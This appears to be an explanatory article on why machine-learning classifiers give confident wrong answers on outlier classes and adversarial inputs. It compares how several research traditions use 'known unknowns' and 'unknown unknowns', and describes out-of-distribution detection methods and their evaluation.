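# Known and unknown unknowns in classifier failure: outlier classes and adversarial inputs

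## How a classifier becomes confidently wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, one label from a list. Engineers build most modern classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels match the people's on most of the examples. These classifiers filter spam, flag malicious software, sort medical scans and identify vehicles and pedestrians in images from a car's cameras.

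Classifiers make ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a distant truck as a bus, and engineers can estimate how often by testing on labelled examples held out of training. That estimate doesn't cover two other kinds of failure. A classifier can receive an object from an outlier class, which exists in the world but is missing from the list of labels. It can also receive an adversarial input, which somebody has chosen or altered to make the classifier err. Some writers call outlier classes "known unknowns" and adversarial inputs "unknown unknowns", but this is not the standard usage. In research on classifiers that must cope with unfamiliar classes, an "unknown unknown" is usually a class that never appeared in training, which includes outlier classes. For either kind of input, the classifier can return a label from its list with confidence close to 100%, so the output can look exactly like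 a correct answer.

### From features to confidence

A classifier works on numbers that describe its input, called features. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, each the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The features of an e-mail might be word counts.

The classifier computes one score for each label from the features. These scores, called logits, can be any number, including negative ones. The simplest classifier is linear: it computes each score by multiplying every feature by a fixed weight and adding up the products. A neural network repeats this step in several layers and applies a simple non-linear function between them. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training means finding good weights.

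A function called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. For K labels with scores z_1 to z_K, the formula is:

confidence in label k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the results add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The classifier gives the label with the largest result, and that result is its confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that softmax is the correct function for estimating the probability of each label when engineers train with the usual measure of error. But the estimate assumes that one of the K labels is right.

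The closed-set assumption is that every input belongs to one class on a fixed list. A closed-set classifier must give every input a label from that list, and the softmax formula has no term for "none of these".

A further assumption is that the inputs a classifier receives in use resemble its training data. The survey *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) observes that most deep-learning methods rely on test data coming from the same distribution as the training data, and that many real applications violate this. A distribution here is the pattern of which inputs occur and how often. Inputs from the training distribution are familiar inputs ("in-distribution" in the literature), and the rest are out-of-distribution, or OOD. An object from an outlier class is OOD. A car in thick fog is also OOD if all the training photographs were taken on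 clear days, but the correct label is still among those the classifier can choose.

Training does little to prepare a classifier for outlier classes or adversarial inputs. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, traces the problem to the training objective, which minimises error on the training distribution and does not account for inputs outside it. Training finds weights that separate the known classes well, and the scores those weights produce for other inputs are a by-product.

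### A kangaroo under three labels

Suppose that a car's camera system has three labels, car, pedestrian and cyclist, and that a kangaroo hops into the road. The network computes a score of 6 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. Softmax gives the following:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Confidence | Confidence if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 403.4 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
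| Pedestrian | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4% | 0.002% |

So the output is "car", at 98.9%. This means only that "car" has by far the highest score of the three labels. Softmax compares the labels with one another and does not measure whether any of them fits, so the calculation does not support the claim that the animal is almost certainly a car.

Subtracting 100 from each score gives −94, −99 and −99.5, but softmax still returns 98.9% for car because it depends only on the differences between the scores. It therefore discards anything the overall level of the scores may have indicated about the kangaroo, such as that it fits none of the classes. This is one reason why some methods for detecting outlier classes use the raw scores instead.

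Doubling the scores instead raises confidence to 99.99%, even though the ranking of the labels stays the same and the kangaroo is no more like a car than before. Confidence therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as on which label scores highest.

A kangaroo can score 6 for car because the network has only had to separate cars from pedestrians and cyclists. If a wide, dark shape low on the road was enough to do that in the training images, nothing in training penalised the network for relying on it, and a crouching kangaroo may have the same shape.

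The scores here are invented, but the gap in the list of labels is realistic. *VOS* (2022), by Du and three colleagues, lists the ten labels of BDD-100k, a large collection of driving images: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. None is an animal. The paper shows a detection network trained on this collection giving overconfident labels to a moose and a helicopter. These are single examples, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

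Real cars have had a different problem with kangaroos. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017), Volvo had designed its large-animal detection with moose in mind, and the software struggled to detect kangaroos when the company tested it in Australia. A driving system has to find an object as well as label it, and softmax confidence concerns only the label.

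### Confidence far from the training data

A kangaroo still has a lot in common with the objects in the training images. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can become more confident even as inputs become less like the training data. If all the features of almost any input x are multiplied by a number α, the network's confidence in some one label approaches 100% as α grows.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Each ReLU either passes on the number it receives or outputs zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

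The inputs αx, for α ≥ 0, form a ray from the all-zero input through x. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each label's score is a straight-line function of α, z_k = s_k·α + c_k. The label with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit, as it would if the kangaroo's scores kept doubling. With two labels, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

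The word "almost" allows for exceptions in directions where two labels tie for the largest slope. These make up a vanishing share of all directions, as long as no region's formula gives two labels identical weights. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network, which seems right.

ReLU networks become overconfident far from the training examples because softmax is applied to scores that keep growing linearly; softmax alone does not cause the problem. The same paper examines radial basis function networks, in which each score is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score is near zero, so softmax gives each of the K labels a confidence of about 1/K. Adjusting a ReLU network's scores afterwards does not fix the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores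 by a constant, only means that the input has to lie further out before confidence reaches a given level.

It is less clear how much this matters for a camera, because pixel brightness stops at 1 and the values of a photograph cannot be enlarged indefinitely. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, but their experiments provide some evidence that images can have the same problem. Starting from images of random noise, they searched for the smallest α that brought confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They then cut the enlarged values back to the permitted range. For each of the four networks they had trained in the ordinary way, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still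 received more than 95% confidence.

The effect is milder on real photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 94.9% on new photographs from its own ten classes and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. That is lower, but still far above the 10% it would be if all ten labels were given equal probability. The 80% figure comes from one fairly small network from 2018 and will differ for other networks, but the theorem holds for any network built from the parts it covers, however large or well trained.

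### Ten thousand small changes

An adversarial input can lie close to the training data. For example, a linear classifier might have 10,000 features, two labels, and weights that are each either +0.01 or −0.01. Its single score is the correct label's lead over the wrong label, so the classifier is wrong when the score is negative. A score of 5 for an image corresponds to 99.3% confidence in the correct label.

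An attacker who has the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.08 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.08. On the usual scale of 255 grey levels, that is a change of about 20 levels per pixel. Each change lowers the score by only 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008, but all 10,000 together lower it by 8, to −3. The classifier then gives the wrong label with 95.3% confidence.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.08, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The total shift averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is 0.0008 × √10,000 = 0.08, so the score stays close to 5. The attacker's changes to each feature are no larger than these random ones, but they shift the score a hundred times as much.

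That factor of a hundred is the square root of the number of features, so it grows with the size of the input. It also means that an engineer could test copies of this image with random noise for years without uncovering the weakness. To bring a score of 5 down to zero by chance, the coin tosses would have to land more than 60 standard deviations from their average.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the argument in general form. If a classifier has n features with weights of average size m, changing each feature by only ε can shift the score by ε·m·n.

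In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on the rest of the input, so the attacker cannot read the direction off the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient instead. For each feature, they computed whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error on the image, then moved the feature by ε in the direction that raises the error. This fast gradient sign method takes little computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the direction for every feature. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, a softmax classifier without hidden layers mislabeled 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network mislabeled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

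A control experiment in the same paper supports the coin-tossing comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deeper network on images with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel. This gave it almost no protection against directed changes, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of the adversarial images.

Linear classifiers were also the first real targets. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few carefully chosen changes to the text of a spam message could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable.

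Goodfellow and colleagues held that the linear argument also explains the failures of deep networks, because such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly by computing where a network's linear regions lie along a line through an input. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should fall in the same region. They fell in different ones, and there was significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Linearity is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, as the arithmetic above shows, but on this evidence it is at best part of the cause in deep networks, even though the attack still works on them.

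### Accident and search

The kangaroo would have been on the road whatever classifier the car used, but the altered image exists only because somebody worked out which changes would defeat a particular set of weights. Bulusu and colleagues make the same distinction between unintentional anomalies, which are independent of the model, and intentional ones, which an attacker designs to make the model fail.

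This affects what an engineer can usefully measure. For outlier classes, an engineer can measure how often animals turn up on a road and what share of them receive a confident wrong label. Such frequencies are of little use against an attacker, because the linear classifier above errs on almost none of the random alterations but on every alteration that follows its weights. For adversarial inputs, the engineer needs to know whether an error exists within the attacker's reach and whether a search will find it.

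Goodfellow and colleagues report that an adversarial input made for one network often also fools networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker without access to the target can therefore train a substitute classifier on similar data and search for errors in the substitute, as Biggio and Roli describe.

An input can also belong to both groups, because "outlier class" describes what an object is and "adversarial input" describes how an input was made. An attacker can therefore start with an object that has no label. Hein and colleagues took noise images, which belong to no class, and searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that would maximize the network's confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence rose from 82.5% to 100%.

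An attacker with no restrictions can always succeed, for example by replacing a photograph of a car with one of a pedestrian. A claim that a classifier withstands attack therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli describe the options. The attacker may want one specific wrong label or accept any error. The attacker may know everything about the system, including its weights (a white-box attack), or little more than the answers it returns to queries (a black-box attack). Some attackers can tamper with the training data (poisoning), while others can alter only the inputs the classifier receives after training (evasion). The application also limits what attackers can change, since altered malware, for instance, must still do its harm.

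For images, the attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the threat model allows. The change is measured in a stated norm, a rule for combining many small changes into a single size. The linear example used the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single feature, with a budget of 0.08. With a budget of 0.04, the same image would have been safe, because the worst available change would lower the score by 4, leaving it at 1. The same change can have very different sizes in different norms. The attacker's original change has a size of 0.08 in the maximum norm but 8 in the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

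A system can respond to either kind of failure with rejection, which means declining to give a label so that a person or a fallback can act instead. A car might turn to another sensor, and a diagnostic program might refer the scan to a doctor. The simplest rule rejects any input for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, this rule would accept both worked examples, the kangaroo at 98.9% and the altered image at 95.3%.

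Hein and colleagues tested such a rule on the CIFAR-10 network, setting the threshold so that it accepted 95% of new photographs from the ten classes. The rule also accepted 78.3% of the photographs of house numbers. They then altered the CIFAR-10 photographs adversarially, with a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm, and the rule accepted practically all of them. Average confidence rose from 94.9% on the originals to 100% on the altered photographs.

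## What "known" and "unknown" refer to

At a press briefing on 12 February 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, was asked about the lack of evidence linking Iraq's government to the supply of weapons of mass destruction to terrorist groups. He replied that there are known knowns, which are things we know we know; known unknowns, which are things we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He said the unknown unknowns tended to be the difficult ones.

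American defence contractors used the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in the 1960s, and shortened the second to "unk-unks". An engineering consultant defined them more exactly in evidence to a 1979 inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia. The consultant described known unknowns as conditions that people can reasonably anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience, and unknown unknowns as conditions that they cannot anticipate.

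In all these uses, "known" means known to people. With a classifier, it could also refer to what the system's model represents, what its training data contains or how confident its output is. Researchers have used all of these meanings, so the kangaroo on the road can be a known unknown in one paper and an unknown unknown in another.

### Models and what they leave out

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) defines the terms by what a system's model contains. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that the model represents, and unknown unknowns are aspects that it leaves out. If a diagnostic program computes a probability for each of 50 diseases, which of the 50 a patient has is a known unknown. A disease missing from the program is an unknown unknown, even if doctors know about it.

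Engineers cannot remove the problem by building a complete model, because, as Dietterich points out, nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. Even if a complete model were possible, it would be undesirable. The error rate of a learned model rises with the model's complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a very complex model would need an extremely large training set.

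His main example of an unknown unknown is an outlier class. His team had trained a classifier on 54 groups of stream insects, and it would have had to give one of those 54 labels to every leaf, twig and unfamiliar bug in a real sample. This definition pairs outliers with "unknown", the reverse of the pairing described at the start.

Dietterich's treatment of known unknowns uses an adversary, but only as a device for calculation. Suppose a lorry can carry 1,000 kg and each crate weighs 20 kg, give or take 5 kg. A planner who trusts the estimate loads 50 crates. A more cautious planner imagines an opponent who chooses the weights within that range. The opponent makes every crate weigh 25 kg, so the planner loads only 40. This is safe but wasteful, and Dietterich notes that an unrestricted opponent often leads to very poor solutions. The usual remedy is a budget that limits the total weight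 the opponent can add. If the limit is 100 kg, the planner can load 45 crates, which weigh at most 900 + 100 = 1,000 kg.

A perturbation budget for images works in the same way. An engineer can also train a classifier against such an opponent without having an attacker in mind. Dietterich cites a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor on the linear support vector machine, a widely used classifier that engineers usually train with a penalty on large weights. They showed that this is equivalent to training against an opponent who can shift the training examples, where the strength of the penalty is the opponent's budget.

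Dietterich treats real attackers separately. He lists five things a high-stakes system must withstand: errors by its operators, badly specified goals, cyberattack, errors in its model, and aspects of the world missing from its model. His article covers only the last two, so he does not say whether a real attack is a known or an unknown unknown.

### Classes with and without training examples

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label the classes in its training data correctly and reject everything else. Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and others developed the formal version of this problem and sorted classes according to what the training data contains. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, extended the scheme to four kinds of class, citing Rumsfeld:

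- A known known class has labelled examples in the training data, as cars do in the kangaroo example.
- A known unknown class has examples that carry only a negative label, meaning "none of the classes of interest". Photographs of assorted animals in a folder called "other" would qualify.
- An unknown known class has no examples, but the engineers supply other information about it, such as a description. A classifier that can recognise stripes and the shape of a horse might identify a zebra in this way, an approach called zero-shot learning.
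- An unknown unknown class has neither examples nor any other information in training.

This scheme does not depend on what the designers know. Geng and colleagues illustrate it with handwritten characters. The digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 are known known classes, and five letters are known unknown classes. The remaining digits, 0, 2, 6, 7 and 8, are unknown unknown classes, even though the researchers knew about them and held them back on purpose.

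The same survey measures how many new classes a test contains. For N training classes and M classes in the test, which include the training classes, the formula is:

openness = 1 − √[2N / (N + M)]

With five digits in training and all ten in the test, openness is 1 − √(10/15), or about 18%. It is zero when the test contains no new classes. Calculating openness requires knowing how many "unknown unknown" classes there are. This number is known in a benchmark because its designers chose the classes, but no one could count all the unknown classes that might appear on a public road.

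The kangaroo can therefore change category without any change in what the designers know. If they discuss kangaroos but decide to leave them out of the training data, the kangaroo is an unknown unknown class. Adding a few hundred kangaroo photographs to the "other" folder makes it a known unknown class, and supplying a suitable description instead of photographs would make it an unknown known class.

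This scheme also separates open-set recognition from ordinary rejection. A classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs may still rest on the closed-set assumption, as Geng and colleagues point out, because the rejection rule is meant for inputs that could belong to either of two classes on the classifier's list.

### Attackers and intent

Biggio and Roli come closest to linking attacks with the unknown. Machine learning began with closed-world problems, in which designers know all possible states of the world. Biggio and Roli argue that machine learning can therefore deal with known unknowns, but that a system under attack often faces unknown unknowns. Their example is the zero-day attack, which exploits a software flaw that defenders have not yet discovered.

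Biggio and Roli add, however, that modelling an attack relies on known unknowns. They recommend that designers write a threat model and simulate the attacks it allows before a system goes into use. Once simulated, those attacks are no longer unknown in any ordinary sense.

They also describe the dangerous inputs as never seen before and very different from the training data. That description fits an unfamiliar object, such as a kangaroo, better than a photograph in which each pixel has changed by 0.08. They propose novelty detection, which is also a response to outlier classes. But elsewhere they distinguish two ways for an attack to succeed. Some altered inputs land in regions with few training examples, where a detector can reject them for being far from the data. Others end up with features that no learning algorithm can tell apart from those of another class. Only the first kind resembles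 outliers, so a defence built for unfamiliar objects would miss the second.

Bulusu and colleagues classify anomalies by intent rather than as "known" or "unknown". They divide unintentional anomalies into novelties, which engineers usually add to the model after detecting them, and out-of-distribution inputs, which engineers usually discard. The kangaroo is therefore a novelty if the team plans to give it a label and an out-of-distribution input if it does not. This distinction is hard to apply to an input that has just arrived, and Bulusu and colleagues later use the two terms interchangeably.

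Dividing anomalies by intent is clearer, but it does not separate expected attacks from unexpected ones. A well-known attack and one that nobody has seen before are both intentional anomalies.

### Confident errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) defines the terms by the classifier's confidence. Its example is a firm that wants to keep its clients' advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. A page that scores close to the borderline is a known unknown, because the firm can see that a person ought to check it. A page that the classifier mislabels with high confidence is an unknown unknown.

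The practical reason for this definition is that many methods for choosing cases for people to check select those with the lowest confidence. This steers checkers away from the worst errors, which may stay hidden until they cause damage. Attenberg and colleagues responded by paying people to find pages that the classifier had misclassified with high confidence.

Other researchers adopted this meaning. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) formally defines an unknown unknown as an input that the classifier labels incorrectly with confidence above a chosen threshold.

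When unknown unknowns are defined by a confidence threshold, whether an input is one depends on the input, the classifier and the threshold together. The classifier labels the kangaroo "car" with 98.9% confidence, which makes it an unknown unknown at a threshold of 90% but not at 99%. Halving the network's three scores, from 6, 1 and 0.5 to 3, 0.5 and 0.25, would lower that confidence to 87.3%, and the kangaroo would no longer pass the 90% threshold either. Neither raising the threshold nor halving the scores changes the animal or what the designers know about animals.

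Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the same definition and mentions generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks trained against each other, as a way to generate unknown unknowns for image classifiers. This makes sense if the term means a confident error, but it would be odd in Rumsfeld's sense, because anyone who sets out to produce such an error already knows it can occur.

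An unknown unknown in Dietterich's sense can cause one in Attenberg's. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trace confident errors to incomplete models and to mismatches between the training data and the cases met in use. But confident errors have other causes too, and Bansal and Weld mention biased training data and classifiers too simple for the task. In one of their experiments on image classifiers, many of the confidently misclassified photographs showed striped tabby cats near a cage. Attenberg and colleagues likewise found that the errors people submitted seemed to form coherent groups and were "not simply outliers". If a classifier labels an object from an outlier class with low confidence, the object is an unknown unknown for Dietterich but not for Attenberg.

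### Five cases in five schemes

The table applies these definitions to five cases. The designers deliberately left the kangaroo out of training and added no negative examples or description. The new kind of attack could be image spam, which appeared in 2005, when spammers began putting messages inside pictures to get past text filters. The familiar class could be trucks, one of which the classifier labels "bus" with 99% confidence. The authors did not sort these cases, so most of the entries are interpretations of their definitions.

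| Case | Dietterich | Geng and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Attenberg and colleagues | Bulusu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo left out on purpose | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown | Unclear | Unknown unknown if the error is confident | Unintentional |
| Object no designer thought of | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown if the error is confident | Unintentional |
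| Pixel change within a published budget | Known unknown if the system models the change | Known known | Known unknown | Unknown unknown if the error is confident | Intentional |
| New kind of attack | Unknown unknown, if his terms extend to attacks | Depends on the object's class | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown if the error is confident | Intentional |
| Confident error on a familiar class | Known unknown | Known known | Not covered | Unknown unknown | Not an anomaly |

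Geng and colleagues sort classes, so a car with altered pixels stays in a known known class because it is still a car. Dietterich's model contains both trucks and buses, so confusing them is an error inside the model. The kangaroo's category is unclear under Biggio and Roli's scheme. The designers anticipated it, which suggests a known unknown, but it looks unlike anything in the training data, which suggests an unknown unknown.

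None of these five schemes supports pairing outliers with "known" and attacks with "unknown", because no column has "known unknown" for both unfamiliar objects and "unknown unknown" for both attacks. Four of the five also treat the kangaroo and the object nobody thought of the same way, because they ignore what the designers expected. Yet Rumsfeld's terms were meant to distinguish the unknowns people expect from those they don't.

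### Are outliers known and attacks unknown?

There is still a reasonable argument for the pairing. A team can drive around, photograph whatever is missing from its list of labels, and count how often each thing appears. Things like kangaroos don't change in response to the list, but attackers can wait until the design is fixed, study it, and then choose their inputs.

The history of image spam in *Wild Patterns* supports this. Designers responded to the first image spam by recording signatures of known spam images and using software to extract text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to evade these defences. Each defence addressed a trick the designers had already seen and gave spammers a reason to look for another. Even a careful model of the attacker may not help because, as Biggio and Roli warn, real attackers may not have the objectives the model assumes.

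Designers can describe some attacks more exactly than any outlier class. If an attacker can raise or lower the brightness of each pixel in a mid-grey, 10,000-pixel image by up to 20 levels, each pixel can take 41 values. That allows 41^10,000 different images, a number with more than 16,000 digits. Nobody will ever look at more than a tiny fraction of them, but a single sentence describes them all, and an engineer can search the set for errors. An outlier class such as kangaroos has no comparable definition.

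Lists of outlier classes are never complete. A team that starts with the ten labels of BDD-100k can add animals, fallen luggage and loose tyres, but it will still miss some objects that appear on roads. Dietterich's potato is another example of this problem. Even a partly anticipated class can cause trouble, as Volvo found with kangaroos.

The argument for calling outlier classes known unknowns and adversarial inputs unknown unknowns compares classes that somebody has listed with attacks that nobody has modelled. Comparing unlisted objects with attacks within a published attack budget would make the attacks known and the outliers unknown. The argument is right that attackers react to defences and outlier objects do not, which matters for testing. But this difference concerns who selects the input, not what the designers know.

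### Two questions and a grid

The pairing mixes two separate questions. One is whether the designers anticipated this kind of input, and the other is whether someone chooses the input in order to cause an error. Either answer to one can go with either answer to the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Nobody chooses it to cause an error | Someone chooses it to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
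| **Designers anticipated it** | A kangaroo deliberately left out of training | A pixel change within a published budget |
| **Designers did not anticipate it** | An object no designer thought of | A new kind of attack, such as image spam in 2005 |

The usual pairing covers only the top left and bottom right cells. It leaves out attacks that designers have modelled and objects they have overlooked.

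Without a standard for "anticipated", a team could write "anything else" on its list and claim to have anticipated everything. A workable rule is to count a kind of input as anticipated if the designers' account describes it specifically enough for an engineer to collect or generate examples and test the system on them. For example, "large animal on the road" is specific enough, but "unexpected object" is not. The system may still fail on an input that meets this standard, but engineers can test whether it does.

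An input's row can change over time. Image spam belonged in the bottom row when it first appeared and moved to the top row once designers had samples to study. The column depends on how the input came about. A kangaroo that hops onto the road belongs in the left column, but a stuffed kangaroo that somebody puts there to make cars misread the scene belongs in the right column.

The grid sorts inputs, so it leaves out confidence, which describes the classifier's output. An input from any of the four cells can produce a confident error, and so can an ordinary input such as a photograph of a truck.

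From here on, a known unknown is a kind of input that the designers know can occur but that the classifier has not learned to label. An unknown unknown is a kind of input or attack that is missing from the designers' account of what can occur. Both terms apply whether or not an attacker is involved, and "outlier class" and "adversarial input" keep their earlier meanings. This usage is close to the usage in the 1979 mining evidence and to how road-safety standards separate known from unknown driving scenarios. It differs from the usage in open-set recognition and in the work of Attenberg and colleagues.

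## Detecting classes that were left out of training

A team that deliberately leaves kangaroos out of its training data can still try to make the car's system detect that a kangaroo fits none of its labels. Dietterich's group faced the same problem with its stream-insect classifier and tried rejecting images with low confidence. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, this rule rejected more than 20% of the insects it should have labelled and accepted more than 20% of the objects it should have rejected. In 2017, Dietterich called these error rates unacceptably high. Researchers have since tried many other approaches, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers 40 of them in a single benchmark.

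### From image to rejection

A typical detector uses numbers that the classifier already computes. The network's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called learned features, that describe the image in ways that were useful in training. The last layer combines these into one score for each label. The detector applies a formula to the features or the scores to get a single number for how unfamiliar the input looks. The system rejects the input if that number is above a threshold and otherwise gives the label as usual.

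Engineers can set the threshold without any outliers. They might run 1,000 new photographs of cars, pedestrians and cyclists through the network, sort them from least to most unfamiliar, and put the threshold just above the 950th score. The detector will then reject about 5% of familiar inputs in use, as long as those inputs resemble the photographs. The engineers still won't know what share of kangaroos it will reject, because that depends on how kangaroos score.

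### Four formulas

The simplest method uses the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this baseline in 2016, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as highly competitive.

Energy uses the same label scores, z_1 to z_K, but keeps the information about their overall level that softmax discards:

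energy = −log [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The logarithm is the natural one, and high energy means unfamiliar. When one score is well above the others, the energy is close to that score with its sign reversed. The kangaroo had scores of 6, 1 and 0.5. Suppose that a typical photograph of a car gets 12, 1 and 0.5:

| | Typical car | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 12, 1, 0.5 | 6, 1, 0.5 |
| Confidence in "car" | 99.997% | 98.9% |
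| Energy | −12.00 | −6.01 |

A confidence threshold of 90% accepts both the car and the kangaroo, while an energy threshold of −8 accepts only the car. The two measures are related by confidence = exp(largest score + energy). The largest score and the energy almost cancel for both the car (12 and −12.00) and the kangaroo (6 and −6.01), so both confidences are near 100%.

Energy works here only because the kangaroo's scores are lower than a car's. Training raises the correct score on familiar images and often leaves the scores of other images lower, but this isn't guaranteed. A kangaroo that shares enough features with cars could also score 12. Energy can be badly misleading very far from the training data, where the scores of a ReLU network keep changing linearly. If the highest score keeps rising, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar.

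Mahalanobis distance uses the learned features instead of the label scores. Engineers compute the average feature vector μ_c for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For an input with feature vector h, the formula is:

distance = smallest value over all classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the average car by 2 in only the first feature has a distance of (2/2)² = 1. One that differs by 2 in only the second has a distance of (2/0.5)² = 16. The second input is more unusual for a car, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

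Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, combined distances with label scores in a method called OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" label to the network's output. OpenMax treats an image's whole list of label scores as a point, and for each class it averages the lists from the training images that the network labelled correctly. This average records a pattern across all the labels, because a photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. OpenMax then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for modelling extreme values, to the largest distances between those training images and their class average. The fitted curve F_k(d) rises from 0 to 1 as an input's distance d from the average for class k increases.

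For a new input, OpenMax lowers the leading scores and moves what it removes to the unknown label:

- weight w_k = 1 − r_k·F_k(d_k), where r_k lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for the top-ranked label
- revised score for label k = w_k·z_k
- score for "unknown" = the sum of all the amounts removed, z_k·(1 − w_k)

Softmax then runs over all K + 1 scores. The system rejects the input if "unknown" comes out highest, or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm printed in the paper has 1 − F_k in place of F_k, which would make distant inputs less likely to be rejected. The paper's text describes F_k.)

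Suppose the kangaroo is far enough from the average car for OpenMax to remove 60% of its car score, and that the other two scores stay the same. The car score falls from 6 to 2.4, and the 3.6 removed becomes the score for "unknown". The probabilities are then 70.4% for unknown and 21.2% for car, so the system rejects the kangaroo.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. They used 50,000 images from categories included in training, 15,000 from categories missing from training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best confidence threshold did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images.

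### Measuring a detector

Walter Scheirer and colleagues introduced open space risk, the risk of giving a known label to inputs far from the training data. Bendale and Boult pointed out that this definition does not specify how to measure "far", or in which space. They proved that thresholding OpenMax's unknown probability limits the risk when distance is measured between lists of label scores. A softmax classifier has no such limit, because the region it labels "car" can extend indefinitely.

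Zhang and colleagues give a version based on probabilities. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector accepts input x and 0 if it rejects it, and let p_out and p_in be the densities of outliers and familiar inputs:

open space risk = ∫f·p_out / (∫f·p_out + ∫f·p_in)

The first integral is the share of outliers the detector accepts, and the other is the share of familiar inputs it accepts. A detector that accepts 20% of outliers and 95% of familiar inputs has a risk of 0.20/1.15, or 17.4%. One that accepts everything has a risk of 50%. A detector could reach zero by accepting only a handful of very typical cars, so a second measure is needed to count wrongly rejected inputs.

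Researchers more often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen outlier as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar input, with ties counting as half. Suppose four familiar images have energies of −12, −10, −7 and −5, and two outliers have −6 and −3. The first outlier has higher energy than three of the familiar images, and the second has higher energy than all four. The outlier therefore has the higher energy in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%.

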